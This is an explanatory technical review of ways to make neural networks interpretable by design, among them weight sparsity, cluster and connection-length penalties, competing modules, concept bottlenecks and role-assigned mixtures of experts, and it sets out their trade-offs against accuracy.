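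One way to avoid losing capability is to leave the capable model dense and train a sparse model to imitate it. Gao and colleagues connected the two with "bridges", which translate the activity of each layer in one model into activity in the other. They found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it, and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. If bridges worked well, they could make a dense model readable without reducing its capability, but the sparse copy would still have to be trained.

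### Reading one weight at a time

A small circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all the text a model processes.

They set the weight to zero and find the places in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes a short rule, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies gives 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.009, the other places account for 10%. A rule passes if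 it recovers at least 75% of the effect and the other places account for at most 25%. It also has to apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that applied everywhere would pass.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably on average over ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
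|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The most useful comparison is between Drori's two models, because they share an architecture and a training text. Sparsity raised the share of readable weights about sixfold. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that most parameters in these models have an explanation, but their count includes the zero weights, which have no effect.

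Some of the remaining weights may have roles that the rules cannot express. Most rules only check for one token, and none can track context such as whether the text is inside a quotation. The percentages also shift by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same. Finally, a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

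### Constraints on activity and attention

A designer can also restrict the network's activity instead of its weights. An activation function called SoLU, for example, makes the units in a layer compete so that a few of them dominate. It gave more units a single recognizable meaning without making the language model perform worse. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the suppressed units still carried mixtures of features at low strength, and a later step that rescales the activity could amplify them again. The model kept its performance partly because it could still use these mixtures.

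Restricting attention seems more promising. In an ordinary transformer, an attention head can draw on every earlier token. Barez and colleagues describe methods that penalize the number of tokens a head attends to, in new or existing models. One of these methods also requires the loss to stay as low as in a dense counterpart. Performance stayed close to the original, which suggests that much of the attention was redundant. But the weights remain dense, so it is no easier to follow what each layer does with the information.

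### Keeping connections inside clusters

Golechha and colleagues wanted parts that people could study separately. They divide the units on each side of a layer into clusters and measure "clusterability", the share of the squared weights that connect units in matching clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If two weights inside clusters are 3 and two between clusters are 1, C = 18/20 = 0.9. Training then minimizes the usual loss minus λ·C, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most experiments used four clusters of equal size, chosen arbitrarily before training, so random weights would give a C of about 0.25. Fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, with the penalty raised C from 0.24 to 0.97, so the penalty produces structural modularity.

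In a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty also cut the number of parameters in the circuits for recognizing each class by about 38%. Golechha and colleagues count the penalized links as less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so the network must have reorganized its circuits and not merely lost those links.

The clusters didn't become more specialized. In the image network, some clusters handled particular classes, such as trucks, but so did arbitrary groups of units in a network trained without the penalty. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on chemistry questions, and found no clusters for particular kinds of question, with or without the penalty. Béna and Goodman had already shown in two-module networks that clearly dividing the connections doesn't necessarily make the modules specialize.

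Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall overall. A small transformer still solved modular addition perfectly with every part fully clustered. In GPT-2, they increased clusterability only until performance began to suffer, so the lack of a drop there was partly by design. The chemistry model, however, did worse with the penalty than without it.

Filan and colleagues had earlier used a penalty and the choice of starting weights to encourage clusters in small, fully connected image networks, and they reported little loss of accuracy.

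A related method gives every unit a position in space and charges for long connections, like the biological connection costs in simulated evolution. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced it in 2023 as brain-inspired modular training. The penalty is the sum over connections of

length × |weight|

A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 2 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same weight across a distance of 0.2 adds only 0.1. Gradient descent can shrink the weight but cannot move the units, so the method also swaps two units in a layer, along with their connections, whenever this lowers the total penalty. A swap changes the network's layout but not its output. Related units end up close together, and a person can see the groups in a diagram.

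Checking possible swaps takes time, so the method does it only occasionally. Penalizing connections also pulls the weights away from the values that fit the data best, so a stronger penalty makes the diagram clearer but the network less accurate. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to networks that choose actions, and adds automatic ways to find the modules and work out their functions. Automatic methods matter because diagrams become unreadable long before networks reach a useful size. In simple grid worlds, the paper found separate modules for moving along different axes.

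### Making modules compete

If dividing a network's connections into modules doesn't make the modules specialize, a designer can try to divide the work between them directly. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) split a layer of 512 units into modules and keep only the most active module for each image, so they don't need a separate router.

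They convert the responses into probabilities and add a term to the loss:

(average entropy of each image's probabilities) − (entropy of the average probabilities)

Entropy is high when probabilities are even and low when one dominates. Suppose two modules have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one image and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. Each image has an entropy of 0.33, while the average probabilities are even and have an entropy of 0.69. The term is the first entropy minus the second, or about −0.37. It is 0 if the first module gets 0.9 for both images, or if both modules always get 0.5. Lowering the loss therefore discourages both collapse onto one module and even splits on every image, without specifying which classes each module should handle.

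Rossigneux and Haroun also ran Golechha and colleagues' penalty on the same networks, which gives a direct comparison of accuracy with and without it. The table covers small image networks with four modules in one layer. Information is the mutual information between an image's class and the module most active for that image. The maximum is 1.39.

| | Ordinary network | Cluster penalty | Competing modules |
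|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, accuracy | 58.77% | 57.67% | 57.84% |
| ImageNet-100, information | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.649 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 47.76% | 49.00% | 48.94% |
| CIFAR-100, information | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.493 |

The cluster penalty and competing modules both lowered accuracy by about a point on ImageNet-100, while on CIFAR-100 the differences were within the variation between runs. The cluster penalty probably reduces accuracy very little in such networks, since with eight clusters it scored 58.74% on ImageNet-100. But it provided almost no information about what each part does. Competing modules were much more informative, with related classes, such as breeds of dog, sharing a module about three times as often as chance would predict.

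Accuracy fell further with more modules. With 16, it was 56.81%, about two points below the ordinary network. A learned router with the same 16 modules did much worse, at 51.00%. The effect also depended on which layers were divided. In single runs, dividing the first of three hidden layers lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while dividing the last two together raised it by 1.3 points. A plausible reason is that early layers compute features that every class needs.

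The method also worked in two larger image networks. In ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.88%, and in a small vision transformer it rose or fell by 0.4 points, depending on the layer. These results are better described as no measurable loss of accuracy than as a gain.

It is less clear that people can rely on the modules' apparent roles. When Rossigneux and Haroun removed a module from the second hidden layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the module's own classes and by 11.4 on the others. That gap of 11 points is hardly larger than the 10.6 they found in an ordinary network divided the same way. The contrast was much stronger in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2 points in the modular network and 6.8 in the ordinary one. Competition also saves no computation in the divided layer, because the network must calculate every module's response before picking the strongest.

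### Predicting through named concepts

The methods described so far leave people to work out what each part means. A concept bottleneck model fixes the meanings in advance. One part of the network estimates concepts that people have named, and a second part makes the prediction from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might first estimate wing color and beak shape and then name the species. A user can see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that were estimated wrongly.

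Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested such models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The models graded arthritis in knee X-rays, where doctors already had a good list of signs, about as accurately as ordinary networks. They identified birds from 200 species with about 80% accuracy when both parts trained together, compared with 82 to 83% for an ordinary network. Accuracy fell to about 76% when the concept part trained first and then stayed fixed.

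The list of concepts limits what the model can do. Suppose there are three equally common species and the only concepts are wing color and beak shape. If two of the species differ only in leg color, the model can't separate them even with perfect estimates of both concepts, so its best possible accuracy is 2/3. No amount of training data helps, because the second part never receives leg color.

Training both parts together can hide this problem. The network may learn to output 0.9 for "black wings" when the legs are red and 0.8 when they are yellow. Accuracy recovers, but the score for black wings also carries information about leg color, so the explanation is misleading. Researchers call this leakage. It may account for some of the difference between 76% and 80% in the bird experiment.

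The problem of incomplete concepts is much harder in language. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues handled it differently for two kinds of task. To classify texts, they had a language model propose concepts for each task, trained a layer to estimate those concepts, and predicted the class from that layer. The model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned one, which is plausible because a few concepts are enough to tell a good review from a bad one.

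No short list of concepts determines the next word of a text, however. The version of the model that writes text therefore keeps the named concepts and adds a second group of units without names. This group is trained not to carry the named concepts, so that a user can still affect the output by changing a concept such as the tone. The unnamed units preserve the model's fluency, but they also do much of the computation, which is no more readable than before, so the named concepts show only part of the reason for each word.

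### Experts with assigned roles

Mixture-of-experts layers seem like a more efficient way to make a network readable, since they already divide the network and usually save computation. Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses so many experts that each can cover a narrow subject. It builds each expert from one of 512 first halves and one of 512 second halves, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts per layer without storing them all separately. Each expert's subject emerges during training. Models with up to about 4 billion parameters scored close to dense models of similar size, so there was little sign that the design hurt performance.

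Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights. If each token used only a few experts, the model could have more nonzero weights in total, and it might run more efficiently on existing hardware.

Other designs assign each expert a role. I2MoE combines several kinds of input, such as text and images. It has an expert for each kind of input that handles what only that input contributes, one for information the inputs share, and one for information that appears only when they are combined. Training replaces one input with noise and rewards each expert for responding in a way that fits its role. For example, the image expert's output should change when noise replaces the image and stay the same when noise replaces the text.

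*Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such roles make explanations more faithful. An explanation here is a ranking of the input's features by importance, and it is faithful if it reflects what the model used. If a ranking is faithful, masking the top features should lower the model's confidence in its answer much more than masking random ones, and keeping only the top features should preserve that confidence better than keeping only random ones. The paper measures both gaps, and larger gaps indicate a more faithful explanation.

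They also tried penalizing similarity between experts, because experts with different roles can still develop nearly the same internal activity, in which case their roles differ only in name. The table shows results on ENRICO, a dataset of app screens.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap when masking | Gap when keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither roles nor penalty | 52.05% | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Roles only | 52.74% | 13.21 | 8.76 |
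| Penalty only | 52.05% | 17.53 | 10.01 |
| Roles and penalty | 52.05% | 29.05 | 16.17 |

Assigning roles did not make explanations more faithful, and may have made them less so. Combining roles with the penalty nearly doubled the first gap. The size of this gain is uncertain because each version was run only three times and the combined version's results varied by about 11 points. But the combination also improved both gaps on medical records and film genres, and the penalty helped in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model without roles.

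Accuracy hardly changed, but Kim and colleagues chose the penalty's strength partly to preserve it. They tried 18 strengths, discarded any that lowered performance on validation data by more than two points, and kept the one with the most faithful explanations. This procedure can show that a harmless setting exists, but not that the penalty is harmless in general.

The experts also kept only partly to their roles. On artificial data where the right role was known, the penalty raised the matching expert's average share of the router's weight from 24%, close to the 25% an even split among four experts would give, to 35%. On average, most of the weight still went to experts with other roles.

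### Comparing the costs

| Method | Largest scale tested | What people can read | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Complete circuits for simple tasks | Large cost: 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Cluster penalty | 1 billion parameters | Smaller circuits, no clearer roles | None to about 1 point in image networks, some loss in Gemma |
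| Charge for long connections | Small networks | Groups visible in a diagram | Cost rises with the charge |
| Competing modules | Small image networks | Which classes use which module | No clear cost with 4 modules, about 2 points with 16 |
| Concept bottlenecks | Language models with billions of parameters | The named concepts behind an answer | Little cost if the concepts are complete, otherwise a limit on accuracy |
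| Monet | About 4 billion parameters | Subjects of narrow experts | Little or no cost |
| Roles with a similarity penalty | Small experts on pretrained encoders | More faithful rankings of features | No measurable cost at selected settings |

None of the methods shows a clear gain in capability, and the less demanding ones improve readability much less than the most demanding one. On CIFAR-10, the cluster penalty made circuits 38% smaller. In language models, weight sparsity made them about 94% smaller, and some were simple enough that people could use them to predict the model's mistakes. The two figures come from different networks and different ways of finding circuits, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off. A fairer comparison would train one language model under each constraint with the same compute, then ask people to predict each model's errors.
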